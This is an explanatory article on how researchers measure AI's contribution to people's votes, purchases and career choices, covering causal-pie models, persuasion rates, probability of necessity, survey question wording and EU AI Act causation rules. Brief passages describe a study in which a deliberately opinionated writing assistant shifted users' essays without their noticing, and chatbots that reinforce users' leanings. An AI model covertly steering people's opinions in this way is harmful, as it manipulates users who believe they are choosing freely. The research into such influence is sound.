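# Measuring AI as a contributing influence on human decisions

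## What it means for AI to contribute to a decision

A contributing influence is a cause that helps to bring about a decision without being its main or only cause. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) in this role want to know how much people's beliefs, purchases, votes and career choices would differ without it. They mostly study large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a request. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Political scientists, economists, marketing researchers and computer scientists work on the problem, and some of their results disagree because they use the word "influence" for different things they measure.

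### One ballot, several causes

Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours on a September evening going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He already had political views of his own. He usually votes Republican, but chooses a Democrat or third-party candidate when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and he places himself on the left on immigration. For the Senate race, ChatGPT's output listed the border and immigration measures that Senator Shelley Moore Capito had supported and included a note that her opponent had less detailed material on the subject.

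Suppose a pollster later asks Johnson for the main reason behind his Senate vote. He will probably name his rule about the party, or immigration. That answer would be honest and even correct, but it would leave out ChatGPT, even though a line from ChatGPT about Capito's record might have decided his vote. The vote comes from a value and a fact together, but people tend to report the value.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman pictures component causes as slices of a "causal pie", in which an outcome occurs when a full set of slices is present. His definition of a cause, reproduced in *Educational note*, a primer on types of causes, lets it act "alone or in conjunction with other causes". Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, retell his example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Removing any one leaves the room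 dark, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. They conclude that there is no "most causative cause", but a question about the main reason requires people to pick one.

The same paper warns against sorting outcomes into classes that overlap. Party loyalty and AI can both decide the same vote, so "votes that party loyalty decided" and "votes that AI decided" overlap. Researchers can instead count votes in which AI played a role and votes in which it played none, because no vote belongs to both classes.

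AI can play a role in a decision without being a but-for cause, meaning a cause without which the decision would have been different. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Georgia Republican who asked ChatGPT which candidate in the state primary for governor was the most libertarian, and it named Brad Raffensperger. In earlier years he had used the local newspaper to find candidates who shared his values. If the newspaper would also have led him to Raffensperger, then ChatGPT helped him choose but did not change his choice. The counterfactual is the decision the same person would have made without the AI, which here is the one he would have made after reading the newspaper. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, matches counterfactual reasoning to the question "what if?" and the pie to the question "why does it happen?"

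### Four questions

People who ask whether AI influenced a decision may have any of four questions in mind.

| Question | A "yes" in the case of a ballot | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI touch the decision? | The voter read an AI answer about a candidate | Usage surveys, conversation logs, browsing records |
| Does the person feel it mattered? | The voter tells a pollster that the answer helped | Surveys and interviews; logs, where users remark on it |
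| Did it shift what a group chose? | A candidate's share of the vote is higher than it would have been without AI | Experiments that assign people to AI, field experiments, comparisons of places and dates |
| Whose decision would have been different without it? | This particular voter would have marked another name | No method observes it directly; experiments can narrow the range of answers |

A "yes" in the top row is called exposure, meaning contact with AI output that bears on the decision. People can easily be exposed without feeling influenced, and even a method that analyzes whole conversations may detect only the influence they felt. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chats with an AI model, looked for users who had acted on the AI's output and regretted it. Its labeling instructions required explicit evidence in the chat. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counts,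 but "I made a terrible decision last week" does not, because the user doesn't link the decision to the AI. This rule keeps out false positives, but it also misses everyone who acted on an answer and never came back to mention it, so the count will be well below the number of people the AI influenced.

The bottom two rows of the table look alike but need different evidence. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit. More than three thousand American women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (the general claim) and that it had caused theirs (the specific claim). The court held that the plaintiffs had not established the general claim for the three lower doses, and left it open for the highest dose. In the two individual cases the plaintiffs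 had put forward for close attention, it held that nobody could establish the specific claim.

Dawid and Musio point out that the individual question is hard because the events are already known and only the link between them is in doubt. The woman took the drug and developed diabetes, but the drug may not have caused it. Similarly, once Johnson has voted, a researcher could know every word of his conversation with ChatGPT and every mark on his ballot and still not know what he would have done without ChatGPT. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, accept that such a question may have no well-determined answer. Data on groups can set bounds within which any answer must lie, so the probability of necessity, the chance that a person who used AI and chose an option would not have chosen it without AI, is generally given as a range.

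Group results can also hide individual changes. If AI moves six voters in a hundred from one candidate to the other, and another six the opposite way, the net shift is zero. The gross influence, which counts every decision AI changed, is twelve in a hundred.

### Four channels

Conversation with a chatbot is the most visible way for AI to enter a decision. The chatbot's answers depend on what the user has already revealed. Rafael Batista, a researcher who studies the behavioral effects of AI, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that reinforces the user's existing leaning, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." In that case, the user becomes more confident but makes the same choice, so counting votes would miss the chatbot's influence.

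Search engines now place AI summaries above the links, and shopping sites do something similar with products and reviews, so people see these summaries without asking for them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the web browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI summary, which Google calls an "AI Overview". People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to these pages, so they rarely checked the summary against its sources.

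Autocomplete can influence people while they write. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had people write an opinion on whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, a language model that the researchers had set to favor one side suggested a continuation. The researchers analyzed 1,291 sessions and interviewed 19 writers while replaying their typing. Writers often started judging the suggestions before they had finished working out their ideas. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the final essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted word for word. Yet the writers did not notice the influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. In an earlier experiment, reported in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants also failed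 to notice that their assistant was biased. Bhat and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case, a strongly opinionated assistant, so their study shows how the influence works but gives little indication of how large it would be in an ordinary email program.

Expectations about AI can change a decision even when the person sees no AI output, and logs of chatbot use would miss this influence. A student may drop a subject because she thinks machines will soon do the work. In an October 2025 survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 16% of US college students said they had already changed their major or field of study because of AI. Among students pursuing a bachelor's degree, 42% said AI had made them give at least a fair amount of thought to changing. The 3,801 respondents came from an opt-in online panel. They judged for themselves whether AI was the reason, so the survey measures felt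 influence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) similarly argues from its results that the perceived authority of AI prediction can reshape choices without any recommendation or change in incentives.

### Comparing people with and without AI

Researchers can't observe the same person making the same decision both with and without AI, so they estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened without the AI, using a control group of people who don't receive it. If 40% of people who read an AI answer choose the cheaper phone plan and 34% of the control group do, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. The relative increase is about 18%, and headlines often confuse the two figures.

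The comparison works only if the groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the AI, makes them alike on average. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its own readers before it launched an AI search feature. Between October 1 and November 7, 2024, the newspaper used browser cookies, small files that identify a browser, to randomly assign 37,561 readers to two groups at their first search on its site. In one group, 26,639 readers saw ordinary results, and in the other, 10,922 saw an AI answer above those results.

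The proportion of readers who got the AI answer varied from day to day, and people who searched during election week may well have wanted different news from people who searched on October 1. The causal claim therefore depends on comparing readers who arrived on the same day. Even then, the groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for those differences and for the week of arrival barely changed the estimates.

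Without random assignment, the usual problem is confounding, where something else affects both who encounters the AI and what they do. Dawid and Musio give the example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients. Those patients do worse, so that treatment looks worse even if the two are equally good.

In browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Part of this gap may come from the searches themselves. Google produced summaries more often for long searches and for those that began with a question word, and a person who types a question may want one line of text and no website. The researchers' statistical model supports this explanation, since question searches drew somewhat fewer clicks even where no summary appeared. After they adjusted for the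 form of the search and for each person's habits, a clear gap remained, but they still declined to call it an effect of the summaries. They also collected the result pages on April 10 and 11 for searches made in March, so some panelists may have seen a different page from the one on file.

When people give opinions on a scale, percentages are of little use, so researchers measure effects in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely a group's answers are spread. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of answers lie within one SD of the average. If ratings of a candidate from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25, a chatbot conversation that raises the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. Using SDs lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

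### How many people use chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. In the survey, 49% of adults said they use AI chatbots, including about a quarter who use them daily. Chatbot use was 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those 65 and older. Six in ten adults said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they do.

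Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) includes the question wording and gives a margin of error of ±1.6 percentage points for the full sample. The comparable share was 33% in August 2024, so use rose by 16 points in a year and a half. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and it now asks whether they "ever use" one. The older wording also covers people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the change in wording is unlikely to explain the growth.

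None of these figures measures influence. Pew asked about use, so a "yes" could come from someone who requested a birthday poem last spring or someone who asks about every purchase. Questions about purpose come closer to measuring influence. About 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. (NPR reported the 42% as a share of chatbot users, but that share is 86%.) Even these uses need not affect a decision. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then keeps a doctor's appointment she had already made has used AI for medical advice, but it may not have changed what she decided.

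The 49% is not an upper limit either, since an adult who never opens a chatbot may still read an AI summary above the search results, or steer his daughter away from accounting because of something he heard about automation.

The limit is tighter for voting. In a later Pew survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from October 12 to 18, 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). If people answered accurately, election research with a chatbot could have influenced the votes of at most about one adult in twelve by that week. The share who voted differently because of it must be smaller, but a question about use can't measure how much smaller.

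## Numbers that can describe a contribution

A shop shows a watch, model X, to 1,000 shoppers, and 290 of them buy it. Even with no errors in the data, AI's share of those sales could be 5%, 14%, 21%, 24% or 48%, depending on what the manager counts.

The shop is invented, so the example can include facts that no real manager could find out. Of the 1,000 shoppers, 400 ask an AI assistant for advice. Without that advice, 100 of those 400 would buy watch X. The advice leads 60 people to buy it who otherwise would not have, and 20 people not to buy it who otherwise would have, so 140 buy. The other 600 shoppers do not ask the assistant, and 150 of them buy the watch. When the shop surveys the 140 buyers who used the assistant, 70 tick AI on a list of reasons for the purchase and 14 call it the main reason.

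### Five shares of the same sales

| What the manager counts | Sales | Share of the 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who call AI their main reason | 14 | 5% |
| Net shift: sales gained minus sales lost | 40 | 14% |
| Buyers who would not have bought without AI | 60 | 21% |
| Buyers who tick AI as a reason | 70 | 24% |
| Buyers who used the assistant | 140 | 48% |

The 14 and the 70 are survey answers and need not match anything else in the table. Eighty of the 140 buyers would have bought the watch without the assistant. All 70 people who ticked AI could be among those 80, in which case none of their purchases would have depended on the assistant.

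Without the assistant, the shop would have sold 250 watches, so the net shift is 40. A manager deciding whether to keep paying for the assistant needs this number because it accounts for the 20 lost customers. The figure of 60 is larger because it counts only the buyers for whom AI was a but-for cause.

Those 20 people changed their minds because of AI and then bought nothing, so no share of sales can include them, however the manager defines it. Gross influence is those 20 plus the 60, or 80 changed decisions, which is 8% of all 1,000. A study of buyers alone would miss the 20, a quarter of the changes. Similarly, a study of only the people who voted for a particular candidate would miss anyone AI turned away from that candidate.

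### Average effect, excess fraction and persuasion rate

Researchers seldom report any of these five shares. They usually start from the average effect. Among the 400 shoppers who asked, 35% buy with the assistant and 25% would buy without it, so the effect is 10 percentage points. Averaged over all 1,000 shoppers, the effect is 4 points.

In the example, comparing the two groups gives the right answer because the 600 shoppers who never asked bought the watch at a rate of 25%, the same rate at which the 400 who asked would have bought it unaided. In a real shop, confounding could bias the comparison. If the shoppers who asked were already keener, so that 120 of the 400 would have bought the watch anyway, the comparison would still show an effect of 10 percentage points, while the true effect would be 5.

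The excess fraction is the average effect divided by the rate among people who had the AI, which here is 10/35, or 29%. This is the share of the 140 purchases by assistant users that the 40 extra sales represent. Epidemiologists often call it the "attributable fraction", a name that Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider a misnomer because the ratio is purely statistical. They argue that it equals the share of cases the exposure caused only if there is no confounding and the exposure moves nobody in the opposite direction. The shop meets the first condition but not the second.

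The persuasion rate divides the same 10 points by the share of people who would not have made the choice unaided. It comes from *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007), which compared US towns whose cable companies did or did not carry the Fox News channel by the 2000 presidential election. The study estimated what fraction of the audience the channel had convinced to vote Republican. People who already voted Republican can't be convinced, so the formula leaves them out. In the shop, 75% of the assistant's users would not have bought the watch unaided, so the persuasion rate is 10/75, or about 13%.

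That calculation assumes full exposure, meaning that everyone in one group met the message and nobody in the other did. Usually only some people do, and the formula then has another step:

persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already choosing the option

Suppose the manager compares the whole shop with an identical shop that has no assistant. Sales are 29% against 25%, a difference of 4 points. Exposure is 40% against zero. Four points divided by 0.40 gives 10 points, and 10 divided by 0.75 gives 13% again. (Field experimenters have their own names for the 4 points and the 10 points, the intent-to-treat effect and the complier average causal effect.)

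Dividing by exposure can turn a small difference into a large rate. In one experiment that DellaVigna and Kaplan re-analyzed, canvassers went to homes in New Haven before the 1998 election. Turnout was 42.2% in the control group and 46.3% in the group assigned a visit, a difference of about 4 points. Only 27% of the assigned group met a canvasser, so the persuasion rate was 26% among people reached who would not otherwise have voted.

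The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as exposure. In their own study, the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 points in a comparison of towns within the same congressional district, and by 0.7 points within the same county. When the audience included anyone who recalled watching the channel in the past week, the persuasion rates were 3% and 8%, respectively. When it included only people whose viewing diaries showed at least a full half hour in a week, the rates were 12% and 28%. The rates rose because the same number of votes was divided among fewer viewers. A researcher studying AI faces the same choice, since far more people use chatbots than ask one about a particular candidate.

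*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the persuasion rate as the probability that someone who would not take the action without the message takes it with the message. The paper shows that the usual formula gives this probability if everyone complies with the assigned condition and nobody reacts against the message. Otherwise, the formula may not describe any real group, and a common approximation of it can exceed 100%.

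In the shop, 300 of the 400 users would not have bought the watch without the assistant, and it persuaded 60 of them to buy. The true persuasion rate is therefore 20%, but the formula gives 13% because it subtracts the 20 lost customers from the 60 gained.

Users may also differ from everyone else. Suppose the assistant had led 40 people to buy the watch and put nobody off, which would produce the same sales. Its rate among users who would not have bought unaided would be exactly 40 in 300. But 750 of the 1,000 shoppers would not have bought unaided, and 450 of those never asked the assistant. If none of the 450 would have bought after asking it, the rate for the whole shop is 40 in 750, or about 5%. If all of them would have, it is 490 in 750, or about 65%. Jun and Lee prove that data of this kind can't narrow the range without more assumptions.

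In a later study, *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, Jun and Lee (2024) point out that an average effect can be small because few people were left to persuade, or because many were and the message persuaded few of them. For example, an AI answer that raises a candidate's share from 90% to 95% has won over half of the people who didn't already support the candidate, while one that raises it from 10% to 15% has won over one in eighteen, though both effects are 5 points. A campaign might look for a different audience in the first case and rewrite the message in the second.

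### Why an experiment cannot tell who changed

The persuasion rate is the share who act because of the influence, among people who would not have acted without it. The probability of necessity is the share who would not have acted without the influence, among people who were exposed to it and acted. In the shop, that is 60 of the 140 assistant users who bought, or 43%. The 21% in the table divides the same 60 by all 290 sales, which include 150 to people who never used the assistant.

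No experiment could have produced the 43%. Imagine that the manager takes 800 shoppers of the kind who ask for advice and lets a coin decide who gets the assistant. Of the 400 with it, 140 buy; of the 400 without it, 100 buy. The manager sees each shopper in one condition only. A buyer without the assistant might have bought with it too, or might be somebody it would have put off, and nothing in the record distinguishes the two. Very different assistants would have produced the same 140 and 100:

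| Brought in | Turned away | Buyers among 400 users | Decisions changed | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| 60 | 20 | 140 | 80 | 43% |
| 140 | 100 | 140 | 240 | 100% |

The last assistant is odd because it puts off every shopper who wanted the watch and sells it to 140 who did not. The experiment still can't rule it out.

Tian and Pearl give the general form of these limits. Write *p1* for the share who choose the option with AI and *p0* for the share who choose it without. If chance decides who gets the AI, then:

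- the probability of necessity is at least (*p1* − *p0*) ÷ *p1*, or zero if that is negative;
- it is at most the smaller of *p1* and 1 − *p0*, divided by *p1*.

With 0.35 and 0.25, the lower limit is 0.10 ÷ 0.35, or 29%, and the upper limit is 0.35 ÷ 0.35, or 100%. The lower limit equals the excess fraction, so the excess fraction gives the minimum contribution from AI. The limits are "sharp", which means that no other analysis of the same data can narrow them. A larger sample makes the two percentages more precise but doesn't bring the limits closer together.

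The upper limit falls below 100% only when the option is so popular that few people are left to persuade. If 80% of shoppers would buy a watch unaided and 85% buy it with the assistant, the probability of necessity lies between 6% and 24%. For an option that about 25% of people would choose unaided, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even if the assistant's average effect is zero.

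We can get a single number by assuming that AI dissuades nobody from buying, which makes the probability of necessity equal to the excess fraction. This assumption may be reasonable for an advertisement, which rarely repels people who already want the product. It is harder to defend for an assistant that compares several watches and lists their drawbacks. In the shop example, it would give a probability of necessity of 29%, when the true value is 43%.

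Recording more detail about the shoppers can raise the floor on the probability of necessity. Suppose the assistant tells everyone that watch X is waterproof but heavy, and half of the 400 users are swimmers. Without the assistant, 50 swimmers and 50 non-swimmers would buy the watch; with it, 110 swimmers and 30 non-swimmers do. An experiment that recorded who swims would show a gain of 60 buyers among swimmers and a loss of 20 among non-swimmers. The manager would then know that the assistant brought in at least 60 buyers, and the floor would rise from 29% to 43%. This works only if the experiment records who swims and the gains and losses fall into different groups.

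Tian and Pearl also show that an experiment is more informative when combined with records of what happens when people choose for themselves. In their invented lawsuit over a drug, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug in a trial died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not. The excess fraction is 12.5%, so the maker seems safe from a claim that the drug killed a particular man. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it.

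The avoiders are half of all patients, so their deaths amount to 14 in every 1,000 patients overall. That equals the death rate the trial found without the drug, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug must therefore have caused every death among those who chose it, which makes the probability of necessity 100%, eight times the estimate from the trial alone.

The numbers are contrived, as the paper acknowledges, and combining experimental data with data on people's own choices does not narrow the range for the watch shop. There, 100 of the 400 users would have bought the watch unaided, which leaves the range at 29% to 100%. The method works in the drug case because the corresponding figure is zero. Still, companies that run experiments on an AI feature usually also know who uses it by choice, so they can combine the two kinds of data with little effort.

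### Why the shares of several causes do not add up to 100%

The measures so far treat AI as a single cause that can be switched on or off. The assistant's 60 extra buyers also had other reasons to buy, and those reasons had a share in their decisions too.

A full pie in Rothman's model is called a sufficient cause, and *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* adds that it must be minimal, meaning that every slice is needed. Drinking contaminated water is not enough to give a person cholera, because other factors have to be present. It is a necessary cause if it belongs to every sufficient cause of cholera. AI will hardly ever be necessary in that sense, because people bought watches and chose candidates long before it existed, but it can still be a but-for cause of a particular person's decision on a particular day.

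Suppose the shop was also running a discount, and each of the 60 extra buyers needed both the discount and the assistant's advice, which makes the two causes jointly necessary. Removing either one would lose the shop all 60 sales. The company that supplies the assistant can correctly claim all of them, and so can the person who set the price. Their claims add up to 200% of those sales, just as the shares for the parts of Rothman's lamp add up to more than 100%.

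The same thing happens in elections. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News moved about 10,800 votes to the Republicans in Florida in 2000, when George W. Bush's official margin there was 537. On that estimate, the channel was a but-for cause of the result even though it moved less than 0.2% of the state's votes. Anything else that gave Bush a net 537 votes or more was also a but-for cause, and there could have been dozens of these.

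Causes can also duplicate one another. Of the 80 users who would have bought the watch anyway, suppose 30 had a friend who recommended it, and either the friend or the assistant would have been enough. Their purchases are overdetermined. They would still buy if only one of the two were removed, so each cause has a but-for share of zero for these users. Removing both would prevent all 30 sales, so the separate shares add up to less than the joint effect.

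Epidemiologists describe this gap by distinguishing excess cases from etiologic cases, a distinction that *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* takes from Greenland and Robins. Excess cases are the additional ones, which number 40 in the shop. Etiologic cases are those in which the exposure helped produce the outcome, whether or not something else would have produced it anyway. If the assistant's advice led those 30 people to buy, they count as etiologic cases but not excess cases. The number of etiologic sales in the shop is between 60 and 140, and comparing groups cannot determine the exact figure.

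That paper also warns about a common misreading. Estimates that the major known risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer have led people to say that the other 75% is unexplained. The subtraction works only if the shares of all causes add up to 100%, and they don't have to. For the same reason, if AI accounts for 14% of watch sales, it doesn't follow that everything else accounts for 86%.

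Adding shares also gives the wrong answer when each was calculated from a different total. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* considers two exposures that no worker has together. One affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30% and triples theirs. The standard formula, applied to each in turn, gives shares of 17% and 38%, which add up to 54% before rounding. Together, the two exposures account for only 44%. Each calculation leaves out the extra cases from the other exposure and so divides by too small a total. This mistake can easily arise when two studies separately estimate AI's share and advertising's share of the same sales.

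Asking buyers for their main reason avoids all of this, because each buyer names one cause and the answers always add up to 100%. The Global Burden of Disease study also assigns a single cause to each unit of lost health. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* argues that this practice, which grew out of the need to put one cause on each death certificate, creates an illusion that the causes are independent. If they were, removing one would reduce ill health by exactly the amount assigned to it. In the shop, removing the assistant would lose 40 sales, but buyers named AI as the main reason for 14. Credit-dividing rules such as the Shapley value also produce shares that add up to the total, by convention.

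In this model, the strength of a component cause depends on how common its partner causes are, as Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. The assistant's remark that the watch is waterproof persuades swimmers to buy it, so the same remark would bring in more buyers in a seaside town with many swimmers than in a town without a pool. An effect measured in one group of users therefore depends on those users as well as on the AI, and it may be larger or smaller in a different population.

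### What the law counts as a cause

Courts have to decide about individuals, as in the Lipitor lawsuit, and usually start by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a but-for cause of the harm. A civil claimant generally has to show that causation is more probable than not, so a probability of necessity above 50% should suffice.

Courts have often turned this into a rule about relative risk, the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If the relative risk is above 2, the excess fraction is above one half. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because the excess fraction is a lower bound on the true probability. Some lawyers and doctors also infer that if the relative risk is below 2, the exposure probably wasn't the cause. Troyen Brennan, in a 1991 article quoted on the legal blog Schachtman Law, wrote that when the attributable fraction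 is below 50%, unknown causes are more probably responsible for a person's illness than the hazardous substance.

Brennan's reasoning can fail in the shop example, where the relative risk is 35/25, or 1.4, far below 2. If the assistant had brought in 80 buyers and turned away 40 people who would otherwise have bought, sales would be the same, yet 80 of the 140 buyers, or 57%, would have bought because of it. The reasoning holds only when the exposure protects nobody, which is plausible for many poisons but much less so for advice.

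But-for tests also give a strange answer when either of two causes would have been enough alone. In the usual example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed by itself. Neither fire is a but-for cause, so neither person who lit one would be liable. In such cases, some American courts have instead asked whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. Each fire meets that standard, and the assistant's advice to the 30 shoppers who also had a friend's recommendation might too. The standard has no threshold, however, and a jury can apply it without any number, so an estimate of AI's share can inform the decision but can't settle it.

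Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the amendments of July 2026, uses counterfactual wording. It prohibits certain AI systems that cause people "to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". On its own, that phrase would cover all 60 extra buyers and the 20 people who walked away. But the article also requires that the system use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, that it appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and that the result cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An assistant that truthfully describes a watch as waterproof meets none of these conditions.

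According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, authorities judging causation need only find a "plausible" link. The effect need not have fully occurred if there is sufficient indication that it is likely. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, though for highly personalized manipulation they may look at specific individuals instead. The Commission borrows this average-member test from consumer law, which doesn't require proof that a particular percentage of people changed their behavior. A regulator could therefore act without estimating a probability of necessity.

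The guidelines also require a substantial impact on behavior and exclude minor influence and lawful persuasion, so an AI system that supplies one small but decisive fact may be a but-for cause and still fall outside the ban. They exclude distortions caused by outside factors that the provider could not control or reasonably foresee, such as depression brought on by events in the user's private life. This is hard to reconcile with Rothman's pies. If a chatbot's encouragement and a private crisis were both needed for a harmful decision, each is a but-for cause, and the provider's liability may depend on whether it should have foreseen the crisis.

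The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.

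## Asking people what influenced them

Of 140 buyers in the watch shop, 14 (10%) called AI their main reason and 70 (50%) ticked it on a list of reasons. The same people answered both questions, so the difference came entirely from the wording. A headline could truthfully give either figure as the share of buyers AI influenced.

### Lazarsfeld and the question "why"

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld ran into this problem while studying purchases. His paper *The Art of Asking WHY in Marketing Research* (1935) gave questionnaire writers three principles. Specification means deciding in advance which sort of cause to ask about. Division means fitting the questions to each buyer's experience. The principle of tacit assumption concerns what buyers take for granted and so don't mention.

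All three matter for AI. A voter who consulted a chatbot will probably talk about the candidate if asked "Why did you vote for her?" They are more likely to mention the chatbot if asked "How did you come to choose her?", unless they consult it so often that it no longer seems worth mentioning.

*The art of asking why* starts from the idea that everyday conversation is a poor model for an interview. Friends tend to care about the same things, so when one gives a reason, it is usually the kind the other wanted to know. Researchers can't count on that. They want every factor of a certain sort that determines what a group buys, and a buyer who honestly names one has still left out the rest.

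Lazarsfeld's approach became known as reason analysis. Jeřábek's *Paul Lazarsfeld's Methodological Innovations and Their Importance Today* (2022) describes it as a method that begins with individual interviews and ends in statistics. Researchers ask each person what their reasons were and how big a role each one played, arrange the reasons in a chain, and then group the people whose chains match.

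In *Reason Analysis*, Kadushin has the researcher prepare by listing every kind of factor that could push a person toward the decision or away from it, a list called an accounting scheme. The interviewer first asks a plain "why" to hear how the person sees the matter, then drops that question, works through the scheme and often finishes with a checklist. In one of Kadushin's examples, a driver says he buys gasoline at the nearest station, but the interviewer has a map that shows a nearer one. Further questions reveal that the driver buys only national brands, a rule he hadn't thought to mention, and that the nearer station doesn't sell one.

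Researchers need to ask about each step of a long decision. Kadushin points out that the choice between a technical and an academic high school limits the occupations a student can consider years later. If a chatbot's remark tipped that early choice, asking the graduate why she took her job will not reveal it.

Interviews of this kind are slow and usually need experienced interviewers. Pollsters with a thousand respondents tend to settle for one question in one format.

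### One buyer, six questions

Suppose one of the 60 extra buyers wanted a watch for swimming. She noticed the discount, asked the assistant and read that model X is waterproof. Without the assistant she would have bought another model.

| Format | Question | Her answer | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended reason | Why did you buy this watch? | "I needed one for swimming" | Causes that come to mind unprompted |
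| Single main reason | Which of these was your main reason? | Waterproof | Cases where AI outranks everything else |
| Tick all that apply | Which of these played a part? | Waterproof, price, AI assistant | Any part she remembers, large or small |
| Rating of importance | How important was the AI assistant, from 1 to 9? | 5 | Degrees of felt importance |
| Division of 100 points | How much credit does each reason deserve? | Waterproof 50, price 30, AI assistant 20 | Felt importance relative to the other listed reasons |
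| Counterfactual | What would you have bought without the assistant? | Another model | Whether she thinks AI was a but-for cause |

She gives AI no credit in the top two rows and a fifth of the credit in the row on points. In the bottom row, AI made the difference.

Open questions and lists give different answers, even on a topic as familiar as the economy. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which one issue had mattered most to people's vote. The economy was chosen by 58% of people who were offered a list of five issues, but named by only 35% of those who answered in their own words. Of those who answered in their own words, 43% named something outside the five, compared with 8% of those given the list. People will therefore probably mention AI more often when it is on a list than when the question is open,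 and very rarely when the list omits it.

Pew shuffled the five issues because people who read a list tend to pick from the top, and people who hear one over the telephone tend to pick from the end. People are also much more likely to mention a topic in reply to an open question after answering closed questions about it, so a poll that begins with ten items about ChatGPT will get more open answers that mention it.

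Asking for a single main reason filters out nearly all small contributions, because people will name AI only if it mattered more to them than every other reason. Someone who bought a watch for swimming will seldom name AI, even if they learned from it that the watch was suitable for swimming. A question about "issues", like Pew's, leaves AI out almost by definition, as it would for Adam Johnson's Senate vote.

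Tick-all lists let people report small influences, but people don't tick everything that applies to them. In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) randomly gave 4,581 US adults either a tick-all list of unpleasant experiences or a separate yes/no question about each. On the list, 13% ticked that a health insurer had denied them coverage, compared with 19% who said so when asked yes or no. Across twelve items, the yes/no figures were 8 percentage points higher on average. Lau and Kennedy judged the higher figures more accurate, because people are more likely to hide such experiences than to invent them.

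That argument doesn't transfer well to AI. Some people may be embarrassed that a chatbot helped with their ballot, and others may say yes because agreeing is easy. The gap between checklist and yes/no answers also seems to grow when an item is vague. In an earlier Pew experiment, 44% of people ticked "honor and duty are my core values" on a list of traits, and 78% said yes to it as a separate item. "AI influenced my decision" is more like that item than like a denied insurance claim. Order also had a strong effect on the list, where people picked the trait at the top about 14 points more often than the one at the bottom, but it had no such effect on the yes/no version.

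The gap between tick-all and yes/no questions can depend on layout. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports a gap of just under 1 point in research that arranged the yes/no items in a grid, and gaps of about 7 and 24 points in two studies that asked them one by one. Telephone pollsters seldom use tick-all questions, according to Smyth et al. (2006), so a poll that moves from telephone to web may switch formats and report a different share for AI even if nobody's behavior has changed. But Lau and Kennedy found that items about concrete experiences ranked in almost the same order in both formats, so a tick-all list may show fairly well whether more buyers credit AI than credit a friend.

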